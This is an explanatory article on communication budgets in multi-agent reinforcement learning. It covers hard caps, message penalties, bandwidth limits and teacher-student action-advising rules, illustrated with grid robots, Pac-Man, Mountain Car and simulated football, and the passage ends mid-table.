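# Communication budgets in decentralised multi-agent learning: limiting how often agents ask for and give information

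## What a communication budget is and what it counts

A communication budget is a limit on how much information a group of agents may exchange while they learn or carry out a shared task. The agents are programs or robots that improve by trial and error. In much of the work on the subject, each agent is a *decentralised learner*, which updates its behaviour from its own experience without a central trainer. Such agents can save each other a lot of time, since a robot that has found the way round an obstacle can send the route to one that hasn't. But every message takes up bandwidth, time, money or somebody's attention, so designers limit the exchange, and the agents need rules for when to ask, when to answer and what to send.

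A *request* is a message in which an agent asks for information. A *disclosure* is a message in which an agent gives information, whether or not anyone asked for it. The agent that requests help is the *asker* and the one that answers is the *adviser*. An agent can switch quickly between these roles.

### Three robots and three landmarks

In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) had three simulated agents learn to cover three landmarks on a ten-by-ten grid as quickly as possible. This task will serve as a running example, with the agents called robots A, B and C.

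The *state* is the situation a robot faces, here the positions of the robots and the landmarks. Each robot has five possible *actions*: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. After each step all three robots get the same *reward*, which is the share of landmarks with a robot on them, so a third for one landmark and 1 for all three. A *policy* is a robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

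Many methods do this by way of *Q-values*. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the robot's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the robot corrects the estimate, by a rule that Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

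Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state the robot is now in. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new experience moves the old estimate. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. Suppose A moves right onto a landmark when no landmark has yet been covered. The old estimate for this move was 0, the reward is 1/3, the best Q-value in the new state is 0.6, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 0.1 × (0.333 + 0.54), or about 0.087, which is a tenth of the way from the old estimate to 0.873, the value calculated from this one visit.

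Learning takes many visits to many states. Even with the landmarks fixed, three robots can be arranged on a hundred squares in a million ways. A robot also has to spend some time on *exploration*, trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. In a common method that Castagna describes, the robot acts at random with a probability that starts near 0.95 and falls towards 0.05. Its *visit count* for a state is the number of times it has been there. This count is the simplest basis for *confidence*, the robot's estimate of how reliable its own knowledge of the state is.

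The kind of help that requires the least communication is *action advice*, which discloses one recommended action for one state. If B tells A to go left, A goes left, observes the reward and updates its own Q-value as usual. The advice changes which experiences A has without overwriting what A knows.

### Why an adviser may be wrong

Suppose A has learned that heading for the northern landmark earns a reward, because B always goes south. Then B finds a shorter path to the north and starts taking it. A's Q-values are now wrong, although nothing on the grid has moved. This problem is called *non-stationarity*. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a change in a teammate's policy can change what an agent's actions lead to, even in an unchanged world. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019)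 illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player favours paper, so the other learns to play scissors. The first then moves away from paper, and the process may never settle. A and B aren't competing, but they can still keep switching landmarks for a long time.

The usual convergence proofs for a single learner assume that the environment's behaviour doesn't change over time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that agents which treat their teammates as part of the environment may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often perform acceptably in practice. In a small demonstration in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022), nodes of a computer network learned where to forward packets. A single learning node converged faster, and to better performance, than two nodes learning at once.

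This causes two problems for advice. B may never have been in the corner where A is stuck, or B may have learned about that corner when C behaved differently. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) point out in *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that a teacher with a fixed policy can use its Q-values to judge whether its advice matters, but that these are likely to mislead when the teacher is still learning. B therefore needs some measure of its confidence first.

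### Why anyone limits the messages

Limited radio bandwidth is the standard reason for a communication budget. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of drone swarms on search-and-rescue missions and robots exploring underwater, where the channel is narrow. When a channel is full, messages arrive late and delay the decisions that depend on them (*Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Communication in Network Management*, 2024). A wireless sensor may instead be limited by its battery, which is how *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) justifies its budget. When the adviser is a person, attention runs out well before bandwidth does, and *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives limited attention as a reason for capping advice.

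Communication between language-model agents also costs money, because providers commonly charge by the token, the word fragment in which these agents read and write. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains a single agent to work within a stated number of steps, tokens or calls to outside software. Systems with several such agents have been slower to track resource use. According to *Communication to Completion* (2025), the mainstream frameworks rarely represent the delay before a reply, or what an agent loses by breaking off one job to attend to another.

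Even if messages were free, too much advice could slow a learner down. Castagna explains that the adviser's recommendations go out of date as the asker improves, so an asker that keeps following them may never try the better action. If A follows B at every step, A never updates its Q-value for the shortcut that B never found. A larger budget can make this worse. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) compared several rules for using advice on a different grid task. With a budget of 5,000 pieces of advice, every rule except asking at random did reasonably well. With 50,000, the rule that uses up the budget as early as possible became dangerous. How an agent spreads its requests over states and time seems to matter at least as much as how many it gets.

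### Hard caps, prices and bandwidth

A *hard cap* is a fixed limit on the number of messages that can be sent. The first advice budgets were hard caps on how many hints a single trained teacher could give. If robot A has a hard cap of 100 messages for the whole of learning, it has to decide whether to use one in the current state or save it, without knowing which states will come later.

With a *message penalty*, the designer subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.05, from the reward each time a message is sent, and sets no limit on the number of messages. Robot A then does best to ask only when it expects the answer to increase the reward by more than 0.05. Nobody can know in advance how many messages the robots will send, and a penalty that is slightly too high may stop them sending any.

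The two are closer than they look. *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) starts from a bandwidth limit and turns it into a penalty for sending. In simplified form, if R is the team's total reward, M the number of messages and b the limit on their average number, the agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[M] - b\big)$$

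and the training procedure raises λ, the Lagrange multiplier, when the agents overspend and lowers it when they have room to spare. In effect λ is a message price that training finds for itself. The catch is that such a limit holds on average, and a single bad episode can break it. A robot with an empty battery doesn't have that option. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) relies mainly on a soft penalty, because training with it is stable, and keeps an adjustable multiplier for uses that need stricter enforcement.

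A *bandwidth budget* limits how much information an agent may send per step while acting. Canesse and colleagues write theirs as

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta$$

where σ is the fraction of the team that an agent transmits to, k the number of rounds of messages within one step, and d the number of values in a message. With β = 8 an agent can send eight numbers to everyone once, or four numbers to everyone in each of two rounds, or sixteen numbers to half the team. What it can't do is save: a quiet step leaves nothing over for the next one, so the timing problem of the hard cap largely disappears and the question becomes what to put in the message. The formula is also kinder than a real radio. It leaves out packet headers, delay, lost packets and contention for the channel, as Canesse and colleagues acknowledge. That gap is common. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning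 with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) reports that few works have begun to deal with limited bandwidth, and that noise and message loss still await full treatment.

### Messages for learning and messages for acting

When B tells A which way to turn during training, the advice has a lasting effect because it changes A's Q-values. When B tells A after training that B is taking the southern landmark, the message helps only with that attempt, and A will need another next time. As the robots improve, they can therefore send fewer messages for learning and eventually none, but they will still need messages for acting as long as each robot sees only part of the grid.

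The two literatures also tend to assume different kinds of training. Agents that communicate while acting have usually learned together, using a central trainer that has access to every agent's observations but is used only during training. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists 26 systems of this type and only six with decentralised learning. Applying results about one kind of message to the other therefore requires an argument.

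In robot football, referees enforce a hard cap on communication during play. RoboCup (2024), which organises the robot world cup, published draft 2025 rules for one league that allow each team 1,200 messages per game, each of at most 128 bytes. A team that goes over has its goals set to zero. A game lasts twenty minutes, so the whole team can send about one message a second. The team B-Human paces its messages against this total. According to its *Communication* page, its robots used to go silent for fifteen to thirty seconds after getting ahead of schedule, but since 2025 they have sent messages more slowly instead.

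For 2026, RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) raised the allowance in the new humanoid league to 12,000 messages of up to 512 bytes, forty times as much data as before. This was still a hard cap, and a July notice, RoboCup's *GameController and message limit* (2026), warned that officials would enforce it whatever a team's reason for exceeding it. But the cap was now loose enough that B-Human went back to sending at regular intervals, a change that B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) attributes to the larger budget.

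### What one exchange costs

In the grid example, agent A reaches a state it has little experience of and broadcasts a request to B and C. Each may reply to A alone with one recommended action. How much of the budget this exchange uses depends on what the designer chose to count.

| What counts against the budget | B and C both answer | Neither answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1 | 1 |
| Occasions on which A receives help | 1 | 0 |
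| Answers given | 2 | 0 |
| Messages sent, of either kind | 3 | 1 |
| Recipients reached | 4 | 2 |
| Bits, if B and C can see A's situation | 7 | 1 |
| Bits, if A has to describe it | 48 | 42 |

The bit counts come from a simple fixed-length code. Encoding one of five actions takes three bits. Encoding one of a hundred squares takes seven, so six positions take 42. A call for help with no other content takes one bit.

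da Silva and colleagues count occasions of help. Each of their agents has an *ask budget*, the number of times it may receive advice it asked for over the whole of learning, and a *give budget*, the number of times it may give advice. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has one pot instead, and both asking and answering draw on it, since a sensor's battery drains either way.

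These choices encourage different behaviour. If requests count, A can use up its budget early in learning on requests that no one answers, because none of the robots knows much yet. Counting only help received avoids that, but A could then broadcast a request at every step and fill the channel that the budget is meant to protect. If recipients count, adding a fourth robot makes every broadcast use more of the budget. If messages count, as in the football rules, a fourth robot makes no difference, and trimming a message from 128 bytes to 60 doesn't let the team send another one. A budget of 100 in one study may therefore have very little in common with a budget of 100 in another.

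### Measuring the effect

Researchers test the team at intervals during training and plot the scores as a learning curve. *Learning speed* is often the area under that curve, which for evenly spaced tests is just the sum of the scores. *Final performance* is the level at which the curve flattens out. Say three teams take four tests each:

| Team | Success rate at each test (%) | Sum | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
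| No advice | 10, 20, 60, 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Some advice | 20, 60, 90, 90 | 260 | 90 |
| Constant advice | 50, 70, 75, 75 | 270 | 75 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why one measure isn't enough. Constant advice ranks first by area, yet that team ends up worst, stuck at the level of its advisers. Researchers who stopped after two tests would have missed this.

The remaining measure is the budget spent, which can be much less than the budget allowed. It needs its own curve, because a team that used up its advice in the first tenth of training differs from one that still had half left at the end. Da Silva and colleagues plot both curves over 5,000 practice episodes, averaged over 50 repetitions.

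For teams that communicate while acting, the natural baselines are no communication and unlimited communication. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, agents succeeded 13.8% of the time with no messages and 35.2% with full communication, which used about 2,800 bits per episode. Sending messages at random moments used half the bits and raised success to 22.1%, only about two-fifths of the gain from full communication. A scheme based on attention, a learned weighting of messages by relevance, reached 31.5% with 2,200 bits. It achieved 83% of the gain with 79% of the bits, so its share of the gain was barely larger than its share of the bits.

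## One trained teacher with a fixed number of hints: Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Robots A, B and C learn side by side, so none of them can be sure that its advice is right. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, avoided this problem by training a teacher first and then freezing its policy. A new student then learns the same task from scratch while the teacher observes each of its states and actions. The teacher has a give budget of n hints, each advising one action from the teacher's own policy.

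The teacher can't see or change the student's Q-values, because Torrey and Taylor hoped such teachers would one day coach people, whose policies can't be read or overwritten. Teacher and student therefore need to share only a list of actions. The student follows every hint, but its starting Q-values affect how much the hints help. If they are too high, untried actions look better than tried ones, and the student puts off repeating the action the teacher has just recommended, so Torrey and Taylor started them low.

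### Four rules for spending the hints

*Early advising*, the baseline, gives a hint in each of the first n states, on the assumption that students need the most help when they know the least.

*Importance advising* saves hints for states where the choice of action matters. The teacher measures *state importance* from its own Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every move in a quiet corridor leads to about 1,500 more points, the importance I(s) is near zero. If one move is worth 1,600 and another leads into a ghost and is worth 1,200, the importance is 400. The teacher gives a hint whenever it has one left and I(s) is at least a threshold t. When t is zero, this is the same as early advising.

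The measure is crude because it ignores every action between the best and the worst. A student moving at random loses 25 on average where the Q-values are 100, 100, 100 and 0, and 50 where they are 100, 67, 33 and 0, yet both states have an importance of 100. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, tried the variance and the average deviation of the Q-values instead, and neither made a significant difference. In this example, both alternatives give the first state higher importance, even though a student moving at random loses less there.

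Under *mistake-correcting*, the student announces its intended action before each move, and the teacher gives a hint only if the state is important and the teacher would choose a different action. The announcements don't count towards the hint budget, although they would use capacity on a real channel. Torrey and Taylor treated this rule as an upper bound on what the other rules could achieve.

In *predictive advising*, the teacher predicts the student's moves instead of having the student announce them. After each episode (one game from start to finish), the teacher trains a classifier on the states and actions it has just watched, then uses it in the next episode. The teacher wastes a hint when it wrongly predicts a mistake and misses a chance to help when it fails to predict one. Some errors are unavoidable because the student keeps changing and sometimes moves at random.

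### What 1,000 hints did

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts, which chase the player 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. A game ends when a ghost catches the player, or after 2,000 steps. Random play earns about 250 points. Torrey and Taylor built two kinds of agent. One uses 16 simple features and levels off at about 2,600 points, while the other uses 7 carefully engineered features and reaches about 3,800.

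In Mountain Car the agent drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The agent loses a point per step until the car reaches the top or 500 steps have passed. Here too there were two kinds of agent. One divided the car's positions and speeds into a coarse grid, and the other used a fine grid. Coarse-grid agents learned the task alone in about 100 episodes and fine-grid agents in about 300.

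Pac-Man teachers could give 1,000 hints, roughly half the number of steps in one well-played game. Mountain Car teachers could give 100, fewer than the number of steps in one good episode. Torrey and Taylor averaged each learning curve over at least 30 separate students. They switched off both teaching and learning during the tests so that the scores reflected only what the student knew, then compared the areas under the curves at the 5% significance level.

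They also varied the learning algorithm. Some agents used Q-learning, the update rule described earlier, and others used Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next rather than the value of the best available action. In the table, "none" means learning without a teacher.

| Teacher and student | Best threshold t | Correct predictions | Not significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|
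| Pac-Man: both 16 features, Sarsa | 50 | 79% | mistake-correcting, predictive |
| Pac-Man: both 7 features, Sarsa | 200 | 86% | early, none |
| Pac-Man: Q-learning teacher, Sarsa student | 20 | 80% | early, importance |
| Pac-Man: Sarsa teacher, Q-learning student | 100 | 81% | mistake-correcting, predictive |
| Pac-Man: 7-feature teacher, 16-feature student | 100 | 61% | all pairs differed |
| Pac-Man: 16-feature teacher, 7-feature student | 250 | 86% | importance, early, none |
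| Mountain Car: both fine, Sarsa | 175 | 45% | predictive, early |
| Mountain Car: both coarse, Q-learning | 180 | 52% | predictive, early, none |
| Mountain Car: coarse teacher, fine student | 120 | 59% | predictive, early |
| Mountain Car: fine teacher, coarse student | 175 | 44% | importance, predictive |

Importance advising differed significantly from early advising in eight of the ten pairings. Mistake-correcting beat importance advising throughout Pac-Man. Predictive advising was worthwhile only when the predictions were good. In Mountain Car, the predictions were right about half the time, compared with a third for random guesses among the three actions, and predictive advising lost its advantage. Torrey and Taylor suspected that the classifier had too little training data, with 150 to 500 examples per episode for more than a thousand features.

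Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reran three of the rules in Pac-Man with a 7-feature Q-learning teacher and Sarsa students, again with 1,000 hints. They measured how much each rule gained using scores averaged over 1,000 training episodes.

| Rule | 16-feature student | Hints gone by episode | 7-feature student | Hints gone by episode |
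|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | – | 3,080 | – |
| Early | 1,910 | 2 | 3,113 | 2 |
| Importance | 2,027 | 10 | 3,162 | 30 |
| Mistake-correcting | 2,086 | 20 | 3,430 | 240 |

Giving all the hints in the first two games achieved 71% of the gain from mistake-correcting for the 16-feature student, but only 9% for the 7-feature student. Torrey and Taylor saw the same contrast and attributed it to the simpler policy that the 16-feature student has to learn. The choice of rule can therefore matter much more for one student than for another, even in the same game with the same budget.

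### The threshold had ten tries

Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one for each pair. Early advising has no threshold, so it had only one try. If all ten thresholds worked as well as early advising, and each was tested on a separate batch of students, the best result of the ten would still be significantly ahead about one time in seven, compared with one time in forty for a single test. Torrey and Taylor don't report retesting the winning threshold on fresh students. This weakens the case for importance advising over early advising, though eight results out of ten are hard to explain by luck alone. The problem matters less when comparing mistake-correcting with importance advising, since both had a tuned threshold.

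The practical problem is probably worse. The best threshold ranged from 20 to 250 within Pac-Man, and a bad choice can waste the whole budget. Taylor and colleagues found that a 16-feature student with t set to 250 learned about as slowly as one without a teacher. Finding the right value requires training ten batches of students with 1,000 hints for each student, which a designer with only one student and 1,000 hints can't do.

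Mistake-correcting also takes up the teacher's attention, which the hint budget does not count. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured this in Pac-Man, where the teacher had to look at about 72,400 states before the hints ran out. In a second version, the student called for attention when its own Q-values suggested that a state was important, and the teacher decided whether to use a hint. Students learned about as well and the teacher looked at about 64,700 states, but the teaching went on for some fifty episodes longer. A human teacher would still have to watch so many states that the budget would save little of their attention.

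### The exact answer for three states

Torrey and Taylor doubted that anyone could calculate the best way to use hints except in the simplest problems. In the very simplest, it can be worked out in a few lines.

Suppose the student will pass through three more states. The worth of a hint in each is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the teacher sees it on arrival. It must then use a hint or let the state go by. This is a small case of the multi-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and may hire a fixed number of them. Zhang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates*, gives the standard solution. Let W(s, c) be the expected total worth when s states are still to come and c hints are left, and let V be the worth of a hint in the current state. Then

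$$W(s,c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(V + W(s-1,\,c-1),\; W(s-1,\,c)\big)\big]$$

The first option is to use a hint now and the second is to keep it. Using it is right when V is at least W(s−1, c) − W(s−1, c−1), the value of keeping it. Because the remaining budget c is part of the state, the same V may justify a hint at one budget but not at another.

Start with one hint and work backwards.

- In the third state there is nothing left to save for. The teacher uses the hint whatever it is worth, and gains 0.5 on average.
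- In the second state the teacher can expect 0.5 by waiting, so it uses the hint only above 0.5. That happens half the time, with an average worth of 0.75. The expected gain from this point is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
- In the first state the hint has to beat 0.625. It does so with probability 0.375, and is then worth 0.8125 on average. The expected gain is 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625, or 0.695.

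Using the hint at once would gain 0.5. A teacher that knew all three values in advance would pick the largest and gain 0.75.

With two hints, a teacher that skips the first state will use both in the other two, for an expected gain of 1. If it uses one in the first state, it has one left for the other two, where its expected gain is 0.625 by the calculation above. The first threshold is therefore 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, much lower than before. The total expected gain is 1.195, compared with 1.0 for using both hints immediately.

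With many states, a teacher with one hint can be very selective about when to give it. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) studies the reverse problem, where the aim is to stop at as small a number as possible. For a teacher seeking the largest number, its result means that over n states the best rule falls short of the maximum of 1 by about 2/n, compared with about 1/n for perfect foresight. On average, the best rule uses the hint about a third of the way through.

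The larger problem also reveals a weakness in importance advising, whose threshold t stays the same however many hints are left. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, studied values drawn from a finite list and proved that plans which don't adjust to the remaining budget generally fall behind perfect foresight by an amount that grows like the square root of n. Such plans tend to run out of budget too soon. A rule based on the ratio of remaining budget to remaining time keeps the shortfall below a fixed limit, however long the series. A teacher using such a rule would raise t after a run of important states had used up hints faster than planned, and lower it after a stretch with few important states.

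### Why a hint loses its worth

In the three-state problem, a hint is as useful later as it is now. This assumption fails when the student is learning, because the student will soon choose the right action in many states without help.

Suppose the student improves so fast that the range of a hint's possible worth halves with each state: 0 to 1 in the first, 0 to 0.5 in the second and 0 to 0.25 in the third. With one hint, the threshold in the first state falls from 0.625 to 0.27. The best rule now gains 0.535, which is 7% more than the 0.5 gained by using the hint at once, down from a 39% advantage before.

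The timing of the Pac-Man teachers' hints fits this. Torrey and Taylor found that the best teachers of 16-feature students gave most of their hints in the first ten games. If hints kept their value, a teacher should save them for the most important thousandth of the million or so states in a thousand games, and only about ten hints would fall in the first ten games. A 16-feature teacher with a 7-feature student also did best by giving its hints early, because the student would soon overtake it. Only 7-feature teachers with 7-feature students did better by spreading their hints out, over 20 episodes for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake-correcting. Some of that delay is automatic, since a teacher has less to correct when its student makes fewer mistakes. In Mountain Car, the best teachers finished giving hints within about 10 episodes with coarse-grid students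 and 20 with fine-grid ones.

Amir and colleagues found that advice helped less the longer the student had already practised alone. But a late hint can still help a lot if it corrects something the student would never have discovered. The team also trained some students in a maze without power pellets, the items that let the player eat ghosts for a while. When these students moved to the full game, they didn't learn to eat ghosts on their own, however long they played, but they improved quickly with a teacher.

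Learning violates the model's assumptions in two other ways. Each hint changes what the student knows and where it goes next, so how much later hints are worth depends on earlier ones. The teacher also can't tell what a hint is truly worth when the chance to give it comes up. As Fachantidis and colleagues point out, the teacher's Q-values are correct only if the student then follows the teacher's policy, and a student given a single hint won't. For example, a hint that sends Pac-Man past a ghost to reach a power pellet does harm if the student turns back halfway.

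The obvious remedy is a teacher that learns when to advise. *Teacher-Student Framework* describes one that outperformed Torrey and Taylor's rules in Mountain Car. When Fachantidis and colleagues tried the method in Pac-Man, it scored higher than mistake-correcting with the 16-feature student (2,145 points to 2,086) but lower with the 7-feature student (3,218 to 3,430). Training the teacher also took 1,000 episodes with each of 500 students.

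In Q-Teaching, the paper's own method, the teacher's state includes the remaining budget and the student's progress. The teacher's reward for a hint is the Q-value of the recommended action minus that of the student's intended action, or minus that of the worst action if the teacher doesn't know the intention. When students didn't announce their intended actions, Q-Teaching scored 2,048 and 3,116 with the two kinds of student, and importance advising scored 2,027 and 3,162. Neither difference was significant. Q-Teaching's advantage is that one learned policy could serve different students without a new threshold for each, but the teacher needs its own training period.

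### Choosing among imperfect teachers

A strong player isn't necessarily a good teacher. Fachantidis and colleagues trained six Pac-Man teachers and had each give a hint every four steps. The weakest player, at 2,493 points, improved every student it taught. Another, which played better, made one kind of student significantly worse. In another test with 30 teachers, those whose scores varied less relative to their average tended to teach better, though the correlation was modest, at −0.3. Consistent play may help because a hint has to be good whatever the student does next.

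Taylor and colleagues tested a poorly trained teacher with a budget of 50 hints in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft. The student had to shoot an enemy from behind a barrier. The students did better than their teacher, but only because they had learned to get killed quickly, which avoided the penalty for each further step. Once they had learned this, they had a much harder time learning to win.

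Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, varied how reliable the teachers were. Their student learned to reach a goal on a grid, and the goal moved among five places every ten episodes. Each place had its own trained teacher, and the student consulted the one that matched the current goal. That teacher was available with probability ρ at each step. When available, it gave its best action with probability ω and otherwise its worst. Mesto and Cruz tested five values of each probability, from 0.2 to 1.0, with 50 runs of 1,000 episodes for every combination.

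| Availability ρ and accuracy ω | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No teachers | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Both 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Both 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Both 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Accuracy had a larger effect than availability. Mesto and Cruz conclude that both must reach about 0.6 before advice helps, but this threshold is specific to their set-up. They tested levels 0.2 apart, and a wrong hint was always the worst one possible, so teachers who make ordinary mistakes could probably be wrong more often without doing as much damage. The student also followed all the advice it received, so at full availability and accuracy the teachers chose every move, and the score of 9.23 is weak evidence of what the student had learned. Unlike Torrey and Taylor, Mesto and Cruz don't describe separate tests with the teachers switched off.

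Limiting how often a teacher is available differs from giving it a fixed number of hints. A teacher who is available 20% of the time never runs out of advice, but neither the teacher nor the student can save that advice for an important state.

In a second experiment the goal stayed in one place, and all five teachers had been trained to reach it, but with different rewards. One had received 100 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, while a "conservative" one had received 5 and lost 0.05 per step. The student consulted the teacher with the highest running total of past reward, choosing the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the 100-point teacher 1.49%. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for consistency over high reward, which arises because smaller step penalties leave a higher total during the many early failures.

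That explanation is incomplete. A third teacher had an even smaller penalty of 0.01 and a goal reward of 10, but the student rarely chose it. The teachers also differed in where they had started training and how much they had explored, so the rewards may not have decided the choice. A cautious teacher also had little reason to act differently, since the shortest path to the goal is best under all five sets of rewards. The clearer lesson is that selecting teachers by a running total favours whichever one gets ahead early, and a student that keeps consulting that teacher gathers little evidence about the others.

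## Three robot footballers who learn together and advise one another

The Pac-Man teachers had finished learning before they gave their first hint. When every member of a team starts from scratch, no one has that advantage, but they still come to know different things. One agent may have explored a region that another has never reached, joined the team earlier, or used a better learning algorithm. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) designed a way for agents to use these differences. Any agent can ask for advice and any agent can give it, within an ask budget and a give budget.

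They tested the method on a simulated football game. *Half Field Offense* (Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues, 2016) presents this game as a quicker alternative to the full RoboCup simulation, which can take a researcher several weeks to set up. Three learners, again called A, B and C, attack one goal. The goalkeeper doesn't learn but runs the program of Helios, which won RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league in 2012.

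A robot with the ball can shoot, dribble, pass to the nearest teammate or pass to the farthest one. A robot without the ball has only one action, moving to a good position according to Helios's strategy. The state consists of six numbers: whether the robot can kick the ball, its distance and angle to the goal, and how wide an opening each of the three robots has for a shot. All three receive a reward of 1 for a goal and −1 when the goalkeeper takes the ball or the ball goes out of play. Each attempt is one episode.

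### One request from start to finish

Suppose A has just received the ball.

1. A checks its ask budget. If nothing is left, A chooses an action as it would without advice.
2. A calculates a probability of asking, which is high if it has rarely been in this state, and draws a random number to decide. In the football experiment, A never asks twice about the same state within an episode.
3. If A decides to ask, it broadcasts a request to every teammate in range.
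4. B checks its give budget and calculates a probability of answering from its own experience of A's state. C does the same independently.
5. A teammate that decides to answer deducts one from its give budget and sends the action its own policy would choose. A teammate that decides against it sends nothing.
6. If at least one answer arrives, A deducts one from its ask budget, however many answers there are, and takes the action with the most votes. If no answer arrives, A keeps its budget and explores as usual.

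A then learns from the result as usual. It cannot reject a single answer because, as *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, an agent using this method follows the answer exactly.

The majority vote comes from Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*. Their student consults several fixed teachers the first time it reaches a state and stores the most popular action. Voting helps when advisers make different mistakes. If three advisers each independently choose correctly between two actions 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But an agent asking for advice in a team of three has at most two advisers, so their votes either agree or tie, and da Silva and colleagues' paper gives no rule for breaking ties.

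Zhan and colleagues also calculated how much bad teachers can hurt. They measured *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with always acting optimally. Their upper limit on a student's regret is the limit for learning alone multiplied by

$$1 - \beta + \rho\beta$$

where β is the weight the student gives to the teachers' policy and ρ is the teachers' regret divided by that of learning alone. With β at 0.5, teachers with ρ = 0.4 reduce the limit by 30%, and teachers with ρ = 2 raise it by half. The student can still end up acting optimally after bad advice, because β shrinks over time, but it takes longer. Robots that all start from scratch are about equally bad at first, which puts ρ near 1, so by this measure early advice should make little difference either way.

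### Why both sides must agree

The football robots exchange advice only if the asker wants it and the adviser chooses to give it. Da Silva and colleagues took this idea from Amir and colleagues, whose Pac-Man student asked for its teacher's attention so that the teacher didn't have to watch every move. A student that decides alone when it needs advice has to rely on Q-values that are still mostly noise. In the Pac-Man tests, the student made many unnecessary requests, which the teacher could ignore, but it also asked for attention in most of the important states. A student that asked at random half the time learned less and took up more of the teacher's attention.

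The student's calls also became more useful as it gained experience. Letting the student call saved the teacher from looking at about 7,700 states after the student had practised alone for 100 games, and about 92,200 after 300 games.

When all the robots are learning, neither A nor B has enough information to decide alone whether A should get advice from B. A can count its own visits to a state but can't tell whether B has been there more often, while B can tell whether it has useful advice but not whether A needs it. Requiring both to agree combines their judgements without either having to send its visit counts or Q-values.

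One of Amir and colleagues' results is less encouraging for the football method. Their student learned less when it called the teacher in unfamiliar states than when it called at random, because unfamiliar states were rarely important and the teacher usually declined to advise. Amir and colleagues expected unfamiliarity to work better in tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as mapping new territory. The football robots decide whether to ask based on unfamiliarity alone, even though losing the ball to a goalkeeper isn't easy to reverse. They are protected because declined requests don't use up their budgets.

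### The chances of asking and answering

If n(s) is the number of times a robot has visited state s, its probability of asking is

$$P_{\text{ask}}(s) = (1+v_a)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The constant v_a, which Da Silva and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how quickly the robot stops asking. A robot that has never visited a state always asks. After 16 visits, the square root is 4 and the probability of asking is 1.5⁻⁴, or 0.20. Without the square root, the probability would be 0.0015, so the robots would stop asking long before they knew much.

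The probability of answering rises with the adviser's confidence, Ψ:

$$P_{\text{give}}(s) = 1-(1+v_g)^{-\Psi(s)}$$

There are two versions. *AdHocVisit* works with any learning algorithm and sets Ψ to the base-2 logarithm of the adviser's visit count and v_g to 0.5. *AdHocTD* is for agents that learn Q-values and sets Ψ to the state importance times the square root of the visit count, and v_g to 1.5. State importance is the gap between the adviser's highest and lowest Q-values.

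An adviser with 16 visits and a gap of 0.5 has a confidence of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it answers with probability 1 − 2.5⁻², or 0.84. If the gap is 0.05, its confidence is 0.2 and the probability falls to 0.17.

| Visits | Asks | Answers, AdHocVisit | Answers, AdHocTD, gap 0.5 | Answers, AdHocTD, gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
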